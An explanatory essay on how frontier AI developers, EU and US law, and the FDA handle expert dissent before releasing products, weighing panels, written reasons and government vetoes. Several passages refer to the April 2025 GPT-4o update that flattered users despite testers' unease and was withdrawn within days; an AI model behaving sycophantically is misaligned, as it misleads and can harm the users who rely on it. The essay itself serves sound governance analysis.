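OpenAI has also started to require more written evidence. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* then announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Their protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication.

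It is less clear how stable the internal side is, which matters because an advisory group depends on the people who prepare its evidence. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. The next day, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

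OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests, adds expert testing and outside evaluations where needed, and then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas Anthropic's statements of belief leave open who bears it. But an outsider with all the results still wouldn't know which kind of evidence would prevail.

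None of this would necessarily have stopped the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The framework covers severe risks, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Sixty deaths across separate conversations would not fit that description. The framework also treats harmful manipulation mainly as something to monitor after release. Anthropic's policy also covers only catastrophic risks. For a fault like sycophancy, whoever runs the product has the final say, under whatever rules the company sets for ordinary launches.

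### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level" (a capability threshold) only if an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. Earlier versions named several councils that might do this. The framework gives no outsider a vote and doesn't require the councils to publish disagreements.

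When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and might reach the critical level within months. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed the disclosure in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* but called it "chilling" that Google alone had defined the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and chosen the response.

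### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on evidence. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in advance and justify the level of risk they accept. They must also add a safety margin that reflects the limits of their tests and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

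The code also requires a company to use independent external evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must tell the EU's AI Office how it reached its release decision and whether the evaluators' input affected it. The public may see only a summary. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these companies, including by fining them or restricting a model.

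OpenAI's framework is meant to satisfy the EU code, but it says only that the company "may" seek input from external experts. A company can meet a legal duty without repeating it in its policy, though someone who reads only the policy would underestimate what the code requires.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess thresholds, use third parties and review the results before a release. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none were. The act also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, whether or not company policy has been breached.

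New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit can reveal a bad decision procedure, but the auditor will see most releases only after they have happened.

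At the federal level, there are only promises and proposals. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

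Three proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, according to Transformer (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than no law, given how much state law it would override. Anthropic has said it will reword the part on state law.

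Neither the EU code nor California's act has a rule for what a developer must do when its tests look good but its experts are worried. The summaries of the other laws and bills mention no such rule either. The EU code comes closest because it requires the developer to explain its decision and the role of outside evaluators, but the developer may still give their warnings as much or as little weight as it likes.

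### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this problem for decades. Before deciding on a difficult application, it can ask a committee of outside specialists to discuss the evidence in public and hold a non-binding vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency did. It acted in line with 262 of them, or 88%. The departures were lopsided:

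| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA followed it | FDA departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 97% | 3% |
| Against approval | 67% | 33% |

By this count, the agency still approved a third of the drugs that failed to win the committee's support. But *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found the opposite tendency. Between 2008 and 2015, the agency departed from 22% of recommendations, and it was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases. The studies cover different years, and they may have differed in how they counted drugs that the agency first refused and later approved. Neither is good evidence that regulators are generally laxer or stricter than their advisers, and neither shows whether the agency or the committee was right when they disagreed.

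The FDA has to give reasons for its decisions. Within 90 days of an advisory committee's recommendation, it must tell the company its decision or why it hasn't reached one, and it must record its reasons. When it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must also publish its review file, including a summary of disagreements within the review team and how it resolved them. If it hasn't consulted a committee about such a drug, it has to explain why. No AI developer has to publish a similar record of internal disagreements.

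Giving reasons did not prevent the dispute over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee considered whether one favourable trial was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that question. Three members resigned, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. An AI developer could likewise ask experts whether a model crosses a threshold and then release it on the grounds that the threshold was badly worded. To prevent this, a regulator could require a new vote whenever the developer changes the question.

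### Where the comparison fails

A drug company has to show that its product works, usually in controlled trials, so doubt counts against approval. FDA staff can also reanalyse the trial data. Most AI developers face no such burden and control what outsiders see.

Drugs also have better evidence than AI models. A drug trial can count heart attacks among the people who took the drug, but no ethical trial can count the biological attacks that a model would make possible, so an AI committee's votes would depend on more steps of inference. Patients can also decide whether a drug's benefits are worth its side effects, while the victims of an attack can't make that choice about a model.

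Speed may be the largest practical difference between reviewing drugs and reviewing AI models. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. A drug also stays the same molecule throughout its review, whereas a developer can change a model's training, instructions and safeguards in a day. If every update needed a new application, OpenAI might have needed one to withdraw its GPT-4o update, unless the regulator exempted emergency fixes.

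The comparison is therefore a better guide to handling dissent than to how long a product review should take. Recording each vote, publishing the disagreements and explaining a departure would take a few days.

### What a regulator could do

Narrow rules about evidence would last longer than a fixed formula for combining it. For example, a regulator could forbid a release while a specific warning remained uninvestigated, or refuse to count a test that had never detected a fault in a model known to have it. A formula could require developers to hold back any model that experts, on average, give a 10% chance of being over the threshold. Developers would know the formula in advance and couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the results. But the right cutoff depends on the harm, and the right weights depend on which faults each test can detect. A law that fixed them in 2026 would probably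 be wrong by 2028, much as Anthropic found its preset tests too rigid after a year. Companies would also learn to choose experts who gave low numbers.

Requiring written reasons takes little effort and leaves room for new kinds of evidence. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to explain why users' approval outweighed its testers' unease. Somebody might then have noticed that user ratings couldn't resolve the testers' concern. However, a capable company can write a persuasive case for almost any decision, and a regulator without the underlying data can't tell whether the case is sound. The requirement would work better if the developer had to state the probability it assigned, the strongest evidence against its decision, the names or roles of those who dissented, and what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic would then have had to disclose in August that it considered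 a doubling of its research pace plausible.

Independent panels address the errors that colleagues share. Newman and colleagues point out that makers of food and drugs aren't allowed to be the sole judges of their own products, and they want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as test against them. They don't count industry groups as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the groups' funding. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. But few people understand both virology and frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Panels may also fall out of use if the decision-maker can choose when to call them. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of the FDA's drug committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A law could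 avoid this by requiring a panel whenever a developer can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold.

A panel's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the developer. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 are over the threshold, and the developer wrongly releases about 18 of them under the majority rule. Suppose a panel with the power to block releases would catch 60% of those 18 but also block 10% of the safe models the developer wanted to release.

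| What the panel relies on | Share of missed models it catches | Wrong releases prevented | Needless delays added | Worthwhile if a wrong release is worse than a delay by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | 60% | 11 | 92 | 9 |
| The developer's results | 10% | 2 | 92 | 52 |

Even a panel that only rereads the company's results might be worth having for a risk of mass death, but for most other faults it would do little except cause delay.

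A government veto is the only option that can stop a company that has heard every objection and still wants to launch. It is most attractive where harm is irreversible and falls on outsiders. However, officials may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack that uses a model they approved but rarely notice when a veto delays a medicine by two years. Officials could also use the veto to punish a company they dislike. And a veto over public releases wouldn't stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally.

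The effect of a government veto depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being over a threshold, and the harm is severe enough to justify acting at a 1% chance. If the government must convince a court that the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold, it will lose, and the model will be released at five times the risk that justifies action. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1%, it will have to hold back the model or add safeguards. The first kind of veto resembles Anthropic's draft bill, and officials could rarely use it before a disaster. The second is closer to the MONITOR Act and could delay many harmless models, especially if the tests needed to prove safety don't yet exist.

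A regulator can choose different options for different faults. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, so for faults that can be reversed that quickly, a duty to give reasons and a tested plan for reversing the release may be enough. But a developer can't take back a biological weapon design that a user has already copied, or a model that anyone can download. In those cases, the case for a compulsory panel, and for a veto when the panel and the developer disagree, is much stronger.
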